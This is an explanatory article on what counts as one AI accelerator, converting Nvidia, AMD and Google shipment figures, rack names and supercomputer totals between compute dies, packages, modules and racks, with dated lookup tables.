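# What counts as one AI accelerator: dies, packages, modules and "GPUs" in shipment figures

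## Dies, packages, modules and racks: what is being counted

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies, analysts and governments publish figures for how many accelerators a factory makes, a cloud provider buys or a country imports. They often give these figures in "chips" or "GPUs", but those words can mean a piece of silicon, a sealed component containing several pieces of silicon, a circuit board, or even a cabinet full of boards.

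Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 can be counted as one rack, 36 "superchips", 72 packages or 144 compute dies. It is a liquid-cooled rack from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia launched in 2024, and customers buy it as one product. Each superchip is a board that joins one Grace central processor (CPU) to two GPUs, so Nvidia specifies the rack as 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. Each GPU is a package containing two large dies, according to a "dies per GPU" table in Nvidia's technical article on the later Blackwell Ultra. Anyone who reads the die count as a package count will credit the owner with twice as much hardware as it has.

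### From wafer to rack

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A lithography machine prints the same circuit pattern repeatedly across its surface, and after many such steps the manufacturer cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The dies that do the accelerator's arithmetic are called compute dies. Nvidia designs its dies but owns no factory to make them. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea produce the wafers, according to the *Business* section of Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026. Such manufacturers would naturally count the wafers they process and the working dies they get from them.

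Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made by other firms. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. An HBM stack is several memory dies stacked vertically and sold as a single part, so a "12-high" stack has twelve dies. The memory makers' sales records would list stacks or gigabytes, which would not be enough on their own to work out how many accelerators the stacks went into.

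A package is one sealed component containing one or more compute dies and, usually, memory stacks. TSMC joins compute dies and HBM stacks using a process called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is named for the order of its steps. TSMC first places tested dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring that connects them, while the interposer is still part of a larger wafer. It then cuts that wafer apart and mounts each piece on a substrate, the base that connects the finished package to a circuit board.

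TSMC and the analysts who follow it quote CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. These are wafers of interposers, each of which yields packages. Compute dies come from separate wafers with a separate count, so a monthly figure labeled only "wafers" could refer to either kind.

A module is a board or carrier that holds one or more packages and that firms handle or sell as one part. Nvidia (2022) introduced the H100, the main product of its earlier Hopper generation, in two single-package forms: a board in the company's SXM5 format for dense servers, and a card for an ordinary PCIe expansion slot. Nvidia's HGX boards carry eight packages. A superchip is also a module, since it joins CPUs and GPUs on one board.

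The next unit up from the module is the server. In the GB200 design, the server is a flat tray with two CPUs and four GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), a slide deck by two Nvidia engineers. Eighteen of these trays and nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs make up an NVL72 rack. A rack like this that a supplier sells as one product is called a rack-scale system.

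Contract manufacturers do this later work. Nvidia names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as firms that assemble, test and package its final products, and those firms handle boards, trays and racks. Nvidia delivers data-centre equipment as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules", so its own shipments do not come in one physical unit. The first GB300 NVL72 systems that Dell delivered to the cloud company CoreWeave were complete racks, each with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*. Dell might record one such rack as a single item, while TSMC would have recorded 72 GPU packages at its packaging line and 144 GPU dies at its wafer plant.

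The same conversion applies to a recent order. Nvidia says a planned Japanese national AI installation will have 13,750 of its Vera CPUs and 27,500 of its Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. If every CPU sits on a standard superchip, that is 13,750 superchips, 27,500 packages, 55,000 compute dies and the equivalent of about 382 racks.

"Superchip" is the least reliable of these units. The older Grace Hopper superchip pairs one CPU with one H100, while the GB200 pairs one CPU with two GPUs. For the GB300, which uses Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia's technical article still counts one CPU and two GPUs as a superchip, which gives 36 superchips per rack. But Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, records that the GB300 puts two CPUs and four GPUs on a single board where the GB200 had two separate boards. The reseller page OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* calls that larger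 board a superchip and so counts 18 per rack. Nvidia has also advertised the Blackwell package on its own as an "AI superchip". An order for 1,000 superchips could therefore mean 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 packages, depending on the product and the writer. Nvidia also uses the term loosely when describing scale. It advertises GB200 clusters of up to "hundreds of thousands" of superchips, while its annual report describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs working as one computer.

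### Why two dies share a package

Much of the difficulty in counting accelerators comes from packages that hold more than one compute die. Nvidia's Hopper packages hold one, but the company later moved to two because it had run out of room on a single die.

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, also called a reticle, that carries the circuit pattern, and it can expose only a limited area at a time. The largest field on ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, a machine that prints advanced chips, is 26 mm by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, about 95% of that. Nvidia had been close to this limit for years. Tirumala and Wong give 815 square millimetres for Volta, 826 for Ampere and 814 for Hopper, the three generations before Blackwell. They explain that the company fills the field before adding another die because signals that stay within one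 die travel with the lowest delay, use the least energy and can run over the densest wiring.

Blackwell has more than 1,600 square millimetres of compute silicon, nearly twice what one exposure allows, so it needed two dies. Packaging has looser size limits. TSMC's *CoWoS* page lists a maximum interposer size of about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 exposure fields, for the standard version of the process. CoWoS-L, a variant for bigger packages, has been in volume production at 3.5 fields since 2024.

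Blackwell's two dies behave as one processor because of the link between them, not merely because they share a package. That link carries 10 terabytes per second, counting both directions, compared with 1.8 for NVLink, which connects separate packages. The link between the dies also keeps their data coherent, so each die sees an up-to-date version of what the other has written, and the two share a cache (a small, fast working memory). Programmers using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, can therefore treat the pair as a single accelerator.

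Nvidia uses "GPU" for more than one level of hardware. Tirumala and Wong describe Blackwell as "two reticle-limited GPUs merged into one", using the word for both the die and the package. On its product page for the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia describes the 72 linked GPUs as acting like "a single, massive GPU".

Multi-die packages are likely to stay. ASML's next-generation High-NA machines print finer detail but have an exposure field half the size, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5000* page. Designers using them for a full-size accelerator would have to divide it into more dies. ASML plans larger masks that would remove this restriction, TechSpot reported in September 2026. Until they arrive, the number of dies in a package is more likely to rise than to fall.

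### Nvidia's main accelerators

The table gives the conversion factors for five Nvidia products. Memory capacity is the maximum per package, and the numbers in brackets are packages per module.

| Product | Compute dies per package | HBM stacks per package | Memory per package | Usual module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 5 | 80 GB | HGX board (8); PCIe card (1) |
| H200 | 1 | 6 | 141 GB | HGX board (8) |
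| B200 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | HGX board (8); GB200 superchip (2) |
| B300 | 2 | 8 | 288 GB | HGX board (8); GB300 superchip (2, or 4 in some descriptions) |
| Rubin | 2 | 8 | 288 GB | Vera Rubin superchip (2); HGX board (8) |

The die counts are the most certain entries. Nvidia's comparison lists one die for Hopper and two each for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Its 2026 article on the Rubin architecture describes two compute dies "on a single package." The module column is less clear-cut because Nvidia sells each generation in several forms. Its Rubin datasheet lists the 72-GPU rack, two eight-GPU HGX systems and a four-GPU version.

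Nvidia's full Hopper design has room for six memory stacks, but the H100 as introduced uses only five. Tirumala and Wong's product roadmap shows six for Hopper, so its figure seems to be the number of positions on the package, not the number of working stacks. The H200's figure of six comes from the same roadmap and calls for some caution, but the H200's 141 GB capacity supports it. At 24 GB per stack, the size the B200 uses, six stacks make 144 GB and five make only 120 GB.

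For the B300, Nvidia's article gives two different numbers of memory stacks. The specification lists eight 12-high stacks, but a correction at the foot of the article, dated September 2025, gives the number as twelve. Both are compatible with the total capacity of 288 GB, which could be eight stacks of 36 GB or twelve of 24 GB. The number of memory controllers is more consistent with eight. The H100 has ten controllers for five stacks, or two per stack, and the B300 has sixteen controllers of the same width. Whoever wrote the correction probably confused the height of a stack with the number of stacks.

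Memory capacity also varies slightly between products that use the same kind of package. The GB200 superchip has 372 GB across its two packages, or 186 GB each, rather than the 192 GB in the table. Dividing the 13.4 TB in a GB200 rack by 192 GB would give about 70 GPUs instead of the actual 72.

The die column excludes memory dies and input/output dies, which move data in and out of the package. Memory dies would dominate the count, because a B300 package has 96 of them, in eight stacks of 12, and only two compute dies. Including input/output dies would distort comparisons less obviously. Rubin has two of them beside its two compute dies, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, so a count of all logic dies would give four for Rubin and two for Blackwell, although each has two compute dies.

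Nvidia's Rubin specification has a row for "Total NVIDIA + HBM4 Chips", which lists 12 for a single GPU, 30 for a superchip and 1,296 for a 72-GPU rack. The company gives no breakdown, but eight HBM stacks, two compute dies and two input/output dies would make the 12. The larger totals must also include CPUs and other components. A rack's 1,296 chips should therefore be counted as 72 accelerators.

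### One accelerator, one package

From here on, "accelerator" means one package unless the text specifies another unit. An NVL72 rack has 72 accelerators, a GB200 superchip has two, and an H100 and a B200 each count as one, even though the B200 has twice as many compute dies.

Counting each package as one accelerator is a convention, which later sections test. It matches the "72" in the name of Nvidia's current racks, but Lockwood records that Nvidia once announced it would count dies instead, which would have made a Rubin rack with 72 packages an NVL144. Other chipmakers have their own conventions. Software also complicates the count, since an operator can partition one B300 into as many as seven separate devices. A package count also doesn't measure computing power, because packages of different generations differ greatly in speed.

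The unit matters most when someone adds up the figures. A chip balance is an account of the accelerators in a company, a country or the world, in which the opening stock, plus production and arrivals, minus departures and losses, must equal the closing stock. It can balance only if every entry uses the same unit or whoever compiles it knows the conversion factors.

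## How Nvidia's "GPU" changed from package to die and back

Anyone compiling a chip balance will need Nvidia's own figures, but Nvidia changed the meaning of "GPU" twice within a year. When it launched Blackwell in March 2024, it used "GPU" to mean a package. In March 2025 it announced that a GPU was a die, and it named its next racks on that basis. By January 2026 its product names were based on packages again. Nvidia published its best-known sales totals between these two changes, and in those totals each Blackwell die counts as one GPU.

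### One GPU with two dies

Nvidia presented Blackwell as a single GPU made of two dies, and named the rack accordingly. "NVL" is short for NVLink, and the number after it is how many GPUs, here meaning packages, NVLink connects. Nvidia's Hopper figures need no conversion, whatever their date, because each Hopper package has one compute die.

### March 2025: every die becomes a GPU

On 18 March 2025, at Nvidia's main conference, GTC, chief executive Jensen Huang announced that each die would from then on count as a GPU. He said Blackwell was "really two GPUs in one Blackwell chip" and that calling that chip a GPU "was wrong" (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2025). He did not apply the change to Blackwell, so the NVL72 kept its name.

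Huang's stated reason was that the old usage had muddled the names of NVLink systems. He added that the way dies are packaged could change, which is the stronger part of his argument. Nvidia was planning two dies per package for Rubin and four for its successor, Rubin Ultra, and a package count would hide that increase. Under the new rule, the 2026 rack became the Vera Rubin NVL144 and the 2027 rack the Rubin Ultra NVL576, so the numbers in the names tracked the amount of compute silicon.

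The rule worked badly for the step from Blackwell to Rubin because the number in the rack's name doubled, although both racks hold 72 packages with two dies each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025) reported that the Rubin rack would fit into existing Blackwell infrastructure, and that Huang thought a name with 144 in it would have suited the Blackwell rack better.

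NVIDIA's (2025) slides for the speech count packages for the current rack, which has 72 Blackwell GPUs, but dies for the Rubin Ultra rack, which has 576 Rubin GPUs. The number of packages doubles from 72 to 144, while the listed number of GPUs rises eightfold. The memory figures on the same slides confirm this. The Blackwell rack has 576 "memory chips", or eight HBM stacks for each of 72 packages. The Rubin Ultra rack has 2,304, which at 16 stacks per package makes 144 packages.

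Critics saw the switch to counting dies as marketing. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called it the third rule of "Jensen math". Under the first rule, Nvidia quotes computing rates that assume half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which raises the H100's figure from 989 trillion operations per second to 1,979 trillion. Under the second, it adds together both directions of a link, so 900 gigabytes per second each way becomes 1.8 terabytes per second. Counting dies likewise doubles the GPU count of a two-die product.

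They also suggested, sarcastically, that Nvidia's rival AMD should count dies as GPUs too. AMD's MI300X package has eight small compute dies, so AMD could then say that a server with eight packages has 64 GPUs. Huang's rule has a real weakness, because a die, like a package, is not a standard amount of computing. The rule works tolerably within Nvidia's own range, where the compute dies are all about as large as one lithographic exposure allows.

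### Hopper and Blackwell in the same unit

Huang used the new unit about 70 minutes before he explained it. An early slide compared 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 with "3.6M Blackwell GPUs So Far" in 2025 for the four largest US cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. A note under the Blackwell figure reads "(2-GPUs per Chip)". Dividing by two gives 1.8 million packages, the figure Jander (2025) reported the next day in *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories*.

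| Unit | Hopper, 2024 (millions) | Blackwell, 2025 to March (millions) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1.3 | 3.6 | 177% |
| Packages | 1.3 | 1.8 | 38% |

The arithmetic in both rows is correct. The die row is the right one for estimating demand on TSMC's wafer plants. The 38% increase is the right figure for the number of accelerators the cloud companies will own, and most people who read "GPUs" on the slide would have assumed it meant accelerators.

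The two columns would not be comparable even in the same unit. Hopper's figure covers what Huang called its peak year, while Blackwell's covers less than three months of 2025. Huang introduced the slide as showing shipments, but he also said that Blackwell had just started shipping. If all 1.8 million Blackwell packages had gone into NVL72 racks, they would have filled 25,000 racks by mid-March. The Blackwell figure almost certainly includes orders, so it should not be counted as stock in a chip balance.

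Another slide in the same deck was clearer about the unit. It compared two data centres that each draw 100 megawatts, and its "GPU Dies" row listed 45,000 for the H100 version, in 1,400 racks, and 85,000 for the GB200 version, in 600 racks. Counting packages again gives a different impression. The 600 NVL72 racks hold 43,200 packages, about 4% fewer than the 45,000 in the H100 data centre, even though they contain nearly twice as many dies.

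### The HGX B300 NVL16

Huang had said he would keep Blackwell's names, but Nvidia applied the die rule to one Blackwell product anyway. Patel and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the HGX server board for Blackwell Ultra would be called the "B300 NVL16", although earlier HGX boards had eight GPUs. They expected it to use a single-die version of the B300, previously called the B300A. Each of the board's eight modules would hold two of these packages, for a total of 16 packages and 16 dies. They suspected that Nvidia wanted smaller packages because more of them would work after packaging.

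Under that design, a B300 would have had two compute dies in an NVL72 rack but one on an HGX board, so B300 counts would have been hard to convert to die counts. Nvidia seems to have dropped the idea. Its later technical article on Blackwell Ultra gives two dies per GPU, and the HGX B300 has eight of those GPUs.

The name "NVL16" fits both designs, since eight packages of two dies and 16 packages of one die both contain 16 dies. Total memory doesn't distinguish them either, because eight packages with 288 GB each and 16 half-size packages with 144 GB each would both have 2,304 GB. For an order or price list that mentions an HGX B300 NVL16, the best default is eight accelerators per board. Reading the 16 as a package count would double the estimate of the buyer's holding. A record that explicitly describes single-die parts would be an exception and would need its own line in a chip balance.

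### October 2025: 4 million, 6 million and 20 million

Huang gave larger totals, excluding China, at a GTC event in Washington on 28 October 2025, as part of a forecast of $500 billion in sales. According to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he said that Hopper had sold 4 million GPUs "in its entire life", that Nvidia had already shipped "6,000,000 of the Blackwells", and that it expected 20 million GPUs from Blackwell and early Rubin through 2026.

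Between the Hopper figure and the 20 million, Huang said that each Blackwell has two GPUs "in one large package". The 20 million is therefore a die count, equal to 10 million packages, since Rubin also has two dies. The 6 million is less clear because "of the Blackwells", on its own, could mean packages, which helps to explain why people have disputed the figure. But CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reports that Nvidia's presentation described both numbers as GPUs. It would be odd for the unit to change between them, so the 6 million probably means dies, in 3 million packages.

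Huang counted the 6 million as part of the 20 million. If both figures count dies, Nvidia still had 14 million dies, or 7 million packages, to ship by the end of 2026. The expected total is five times Hopper's 4 million when counted in dies, but only two and a half times when counted in packages.

Press coverage often left unclear what Nvidia was counting. CRN reported the 6 million and 20 million GPUs without mentioning that each package contains two, and it put Hopper's sales at four billion. The summary above the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* described the 6 million as "units" that Nvidia expected to ship over five quarters, although Huang had said they had already shipped. The speech is therefore a better source for these totals than the coverage.

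Even the speech used "GPU" in both senses. Huang said the Blackwell NVL72 has 72 GPUs, which is the number of packages. He also said Grace Blackwell was ten times as fast "per GPU" as the H200 with only twice the transistors, a comparison that makes sense only for a whole package. He then described a tray from a Rubin rack as holding "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs", counting each die as a GPU. Whether or not Nvidia intended it, each choice made its figures look better, because counting dies raised the sales total and counting packages raised the speed per GPU.

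Orders announced at the same event appear to be counted in packages. CRN reported that Nvidia and Oracle would build two machines for the US Department of Energy, one with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and one with 10,000. Together they would provide 2,200 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), or 20 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) per GPU. Nvidia's March slides list a Blackwell Ultra package at 15 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic without the assumption about zeros. A more generous rating could plausibly bring a package to 20, but a single die, at 7.5 petaflops on the same basis, would fall far short. The 110,000 GPUs are almost certainly packages, so it would be a mistake to halve the figure because Huang counted dies elsewhere that day.

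### The return to NVL72

The NVL144 name lasted less than a year, although the planned number of packages stayed at 72 throughout. Nvidia was still using the name on 13 October 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it was donating the Vera Rubin NVL144 design to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Two weeks later, in Washington, Huang introduced the Rubin rack as the third generation of NVLink 72. In January 2026, at the CES trade show, Nvidia presented it as the Vera Rubin NVL72.

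Huang had argued for the first change on stage. An editor's note on one of Nvidia's blog posts explains the second only as "a branding change". Nvidia may have changed back because customers already knew the NVL72, the new rack had the same number of packages, and programmers treat each package as one accelerator, but this is a guess.

The edited October 2025 post now mixes package and die counts. Nvidia replaced "NVL144" with "NVL72" in the text but still lists 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs for the later rack, which is the old die count. A reader would conclude that the later rack holds eight times as many GPUs, when the plan was for twice as many packages. Nvidia's web pages from 2025 may not show what the company wrote that year, so a dated copy or a news report from the time is a better source to cite.

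### What NVL144, NVL576 and NVL1152 mean now

Nvidia extended the package rule to its future systems at GTC in March 2026, reusing two old names for new machines.

"NVL144" originally meant the Rubin rack with 72 packages. It now means a rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages, built to the Kyber design. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote, Huang says that Kyber connects 144 GPUs in one NVLink domain, a group of GPUs that all communicate through NVLink. These GPUs are packages, because Lockwood counted 36 sleds in the rack on display, each with four GPU sockets, for a total of 144.

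"NVL576" was the 2025 name for a single Kyber rack. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that the 576 came from counting 144 GPUs with four compute dies each. The name now means eight racks with 72 Rubin Ultra packages each, according to NVIDIA's technical article on the Rubin systems. That is 576 packages, four times as many as in the old NVL576, which corresponds to what Nvidia now calls the NVL144.

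Nvidia has also built a working Blackwell prototype of the NVL576, called Polyphe, from GB200 hardware. It has 576 packages and 1,152 compute dies. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, their review of that year's conference, expected the Rubin Ultra version to appear only in low volumes for testing. The name NVL576 may therefore appear more often in presentations than in sales records.

Kyber's internal layout also changed between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 design had 72 boards, each with two GPU packages and two CPUs, while the 2026 design has 36 boards, each with four GPU packages and two CPUs. Both designs have 144 GPU packages per rack, but the number of CPUs fell from 144 to 72. Anyone who estimates the number of GPU packages from a CPU count therefore has to know which design the count refers to.

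The "NVL1152" will be eight joined Kyber racks with 1,152 packages from Feynman, the generation after Rubin. The name had an earlier, unofficial use. In 2025, Patel and colleagues saw signs from Nvidia's suppliers of an "NVL1,152" with 288 four-die packages. That number counted dies, so the system would have had a quarter as many packages as the one Nvidia announced a year later.

Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin POD as an installation of 40 racks with 1,152 Rubin GPUs. It has the same number of accelerators as the NVL1152 but is a different machine. At 72 packages per rack, its GPUs fill 16 NVL72 racks, and the other 24 hold equipment such as CPUs, storage and network switches.

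### Rubin Ultra after the redesign

Package-based names are easier to use in an inventory, but, as Huang pointed out in 2025, they don't show how much silicon a package contains. Rubin Ultra, for example, was still a four-die package in March 2026, although Patel and colleagues noted that it "will be redone". According to reports in June 2026, Nvidia has cancelled the four-die version.

This affects any forecast in "Rubin Ultra units". Under the original design, a forecast of 1 million units meant 4 million compute dies and 16 million HBM stacks. If Nvidia instead sells a package like the standard Rubin, with two dies and eight stacks, the same forecast means 2 million dies and 8 million stacks. Those units would also provide roughly half the computing power, judging by Nvidia's 2025 slides, which listed 100 petaflops for the four-die package and 50 for the two-die one.

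A forecast based on wafer supply would change in the opposite direction. The 4 million dies that would have made 1 million four-die packages could make 2 million two-die packages, if memory and packaging supply allows, so the number of accelerators would double with no extra compute silicon. Old and new forecasts of Rubin Ultra sales are comparable only if each one includes the number of dies per package it assumed.

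A Kyber NVL144 rack would keep its name if it were filled with two-die packages, even though it would have 288 compute dies instead of 576. Under the March 2025 naming rule, which counted dies, the same redesign would have changed the name from NVL576 to NVL288.

### Sales totals and product names can differ

When Nvidia returned to the name NVL72, it went back to counting packages in its rack names, but it did not convert the sales totals it had already published. The 20 million GPUs in its October 2025 figure are 10 million packages, and that figure counts each Rubin package as two GPUs, while the rack name now counts it as one.

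Nvidia's next big outlook avoided the problem by forecasting revenue. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Huang saw at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027. He gave no GPU total with that figure in the keynote. He described manufacturing capacity in racks, saying that suppliers could make "thousands a week". A thousand NVL72 racks would contain 72,000 packages.

GPU counts for individual projects seem to be counts of packages. The planned Japanese installation has two Rubin GPUs for each CPU, which matches the two packages on a standard superchip rather than their four dies.

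Nvidia's next company-wide total may still not count packages. If it does, comparing it directly with the earlier 20 million dies would greatly understate growth. A new total of 20 million packages would be twice the old one, but the two figures would look the same. When Nvidia does not state the unit, readers can usually work it out from the number of CPUs, racks or memory stacks, or from computing rates.

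### Dated lookup table

The table converts the main statements to packages. For Rubin Ultra it uses the four-die design that Nvidia had announced at the time.

| Date | Nvidia's figure or name | What it counts | Package equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Blackwell NVL72 | Packages | 72 |
| March 2025 | 1.3 million Hopper GPUs, four cloud companies, 2024 | Dies and packages are the same | 1.3 million |
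| March 2025 | 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs, same companies, 2025 so far | Dies, probably including orders | 1.8 million |
| March 2025 | 85,000 GPU dies in a 100-megawatt GB200 data centre | Dies | About 43,000 |
| March 2025 | HGX B300 NVL16 | Dies | 8 (16 in the single-die plan) |
| March 2025 | Vera Rubin NVL144 | Dies | 72 |
| March 2025 | Rubin Ultra NVL576, one rack | Dies | 144 |
| October 2025 | 4 million Hopper GPUs, excluding China | Dies and packages are the same | 4 million |
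| October 2025 | 6 million Blackwells shipped, excluding China | Probably dies | 3 million |
| October 2025 | 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs through 2026, excluding China | Dies | 10 million |
| October 2025 | 110,000 Blackwell GPUs for the Department of Energy | Almost certainly packages | 110,000 |
| January 2026 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Packages | 72 |
| March 2026 | Rubin Ultra NVL144, one Kyber rack | Packages | 144 |
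| March 2026 | Rubin Ultra NVL576, eight racks | Packages | 576 |
| March 2026 | Feynman NVL1152, eight Kyber racks | Packages | 1,152 |
| March 2026 | Vera Rubin POD, 1,152 Rubin GPUs | Packages | 1,152 |
| March 2026 | $1 trillion outlook, 2025 through 2027 | Revenue | None without prices |

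## How other chipmakers and supercomputer operators count

Accelerators with two compute dies, and the confusion over whether to count them once or twice, predate Blackwell. AMD launched one in 2021, and supercomputer operators were calling each of its dies a GPU well before Huang told his audience to count that way. Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cerebras use their own conventions.

Software adds another unit, the logical device, which is whatever a program lists as one accelerator. It may be a whole package, one die or part of a die. Operators often take their inventories from software, so a reader needs to know how many logical devices each product can appear as.

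### AMD's MI250X and the two counts of Frontier

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier, the first exascale supercomputer, uses AMD MI250X accelerators, each of which is a single package with two compute dies. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* lists 9,856 nodes, or servers, with four MI250Xs each. But Slurm, the program that assigns jobs to nodes, and AMD's runtime software both list eight GPUs per node, so the guide uses "GPU" to mean a die. Frontier has 78,848 GPUs by that definition, or 39,424 if each package counts as one.

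The software lists the dies separately because each has its own 64 GB of memory, which it can read at 1.6 terabytes per second, while the link to its neighbour carries only 0.2 in each direction. Blackwell's link between dies is 25 times as fast. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 3 Compute Architecture* (2023) explains that programmers have to divide work between the two halves of an MI250X themselves because the memory is split. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier Architecture Overview*, a set of training slides, recommends writing programs as if each node had eight GPUs. Pawsey, an Australian supercomputing centre, likewise tells users of its MI250X machine that four cards equal eight Slurm GPUs.

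Published totals for Frontier also differ because they are based on different node counts. The research organisation Epoch AI multiplies 9,408 nodes by four in its dataset of computing clusters. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) multiplies the same number by eight to get 75,264 "effective GPUs". Tom's Hardware's *Frontier trained a ChatGPT-sized large language model* gives 9,472 CPUs, which implies 9,472 nodes at one CPU per node.

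TOP500's *Frontier*, the machine's entry in the ranking of the fastest supercomputers, lists 9,066,176 cores but no GPU count. A Frontier node has 64 CPU cores and eight GPU dies with 110 compute units each, for a total of 944 cores if each compute unit counts as a core. The published figure is exactly 9,604 times 944, so it almost certainly describes 9,604 nodes.

| Source of the node count | Nodes | Packages | Compute dies |
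|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 9,408 | 37,632 | 75,264 |
| Tom's Hardware | 9,472 | 37,888 | 75,776 |
| TOP500, from cores | 9,604 | 38,416 | 76,832 |
| Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility | 9,856 | 39,424 | 78,848 |

Counting dies instead of packages doubles the total, while the node counts differ by less than 5%. Some of that 5% is probably because the machine grew, since an earlier description listed 74 cabinets and the current guide lists 77.

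Mixing the two units has produced at least one wrong headline. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) reports testing the training of a trillion-parameter model on "3072 MI250X GPUs". A footnote defines "GPU" as one die, so the run used 1,536 packages in 384 nodes. Tom's Hardware divided the 3,072 dies by Frontier's 37,888 packages and reported that the job had needed 8% of the machine's GPUs, when the correct share is about 4%. A reader commenting under the article compared the 3,072 with 384 GPUs in a similar project on Intel's Aurora supercomputer and thought the article made AMD look as if it needed eight times as many, but the ratio is four when counted in packages.

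Other researchers who reuse the numbers may also leave out the footnote. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) lists "8 MI250X" GPUs in each Frontier node, each with 64 GB of memory. Both figures are for individual dies, but MI250X is the name of the whole package, which has 128 GB. Readers can therefore spot the mistake from the memory figure alone.

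### The MI300X: eight dies sold as one GPU

AMD's next-generation MI300X has eight compute dies, four times as many as the MI250X, but software lists it as only one GPU by default. The eight dies sit on four larger dies that handle input and output and connect them to a shared pool of memory, so a program can use all 304 compute units together.

An operator can configure one AMD MI300X to appear as one, two, four or eight GPUs, according to AMD's *GPU partitioning*. Each mode must divide the compute dies evenly, so an MI300X cannot appear as three GPUs, but the related MI300A, which has six compute dies, can. The MI300A also has CPU dies in the same package, so anyone who adds up CPUs and accelerators separately may count it twice.

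Partitioning is useful for small jobs, such as the molecular simulations in AMD's *Applying Compute Partitioning for Workloads on MI300X GPUs*, because eight of them can run side by side on one package. It also makes a server with eight MI300Xs report 64 GPUs, a number that Patel and colleagues had suggested as a joke about Nvidia's counting.

One server can contain both partitioned and undivided packages. A device list that an engineer posted on the bug tracker of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, runs up to GPU 14. The entries up to GPU 7 appear to be partitions, and the last seven are undivided. The server most likely has eight packages, one of them split into eight, which makes 15 devices. Dividing 15 by eight would give about two packages, and counting every device as a package would give 15, both far from the likely eight.

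### Google's chips, cores and devices

Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units or TPUs, and counts them in "chips". Through the 2025 generation, Ironwood, each chip is one package. Google also uses a dedicated network to join chips into pods, whose size depends on the product. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 8,960 chips for a v5p pod, 256 for a v6e pod and 9,216 for an Ironwood pod. An order for "ten pods" could therefore mean 2,560 accelerators if they are v6e pods or 92,160 if they are Ironwood pods.

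Google's chips contain TensorCores, which are large blocks of circuits that multiply matrices. Nvidia uses almost the same name for a much smaller unit. An Nvidia H100 has 528 Tensor Cores, while Google's Ironwood chip has two TensorCores.

Ironwood was the first TPU with two compute dies, according to slides that Google (2025) presented at the Hot Chips conference. Each die has one TensorCore and its own 96 GB of memory. JAX, Google's software library for numerical computing, lists each die as a separate device, so a virtual machine with four Ironwood chips has eight JAX devices. A full pod has 9,216 packages but 18,432 compute dies and JAX devices. In this respect Ironwood resembles the MI250X more than Blackwell. Google's two previous large training chips, v4 and v5p, each appeared as one device. Google gave that up with Ironwood and kept the dies' memory separate because this design made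 the chip cheaper and more efficient to manufacture.

The number of devices is not a reliable guide to the number of dies. The TPU v3 and v5p each have two cores on one die, but the v3 appeared as two devices, while software combines the v5p's cores into one device.

| TPU | Compute dies | TensorCores | Devices in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| v5p | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| v6e | 1 | 1 | 1 |
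| Ironwood | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The number in Google's TPU rental names counts TensorCores in some generations and chips in others. The 8 in "v5p-8" means eight TensorCores, or four chips, while the 8 in "v6e-8" means eight chips. Anyone counting chips from a usage log that records only these names has to convert each generation separately.

For the 2026 generation, Google split the line into the TPU 8t, mainly for training, and the TPU 8i, mainly for running finished models. It still counts chips. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, describe an 8t pod of 9,600 chips. That pod fills 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so each rack holds 32 chips. Both the 8t and the 8i have four TPUs per tray.

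The 8i has two compute dies with one TensorCore each, plus an input/output die. Google has moved some arithmetic onto the input/output die, where a small engine combines results from different chips. A compute-die count can still sensibly exclude this die, since the main matrix arithmetic happens on the other two. Software will probably list two devices per 8i, as it does for Ironwood, because the cores are again on separate dies and Google promises that existing Ironwood code will run.

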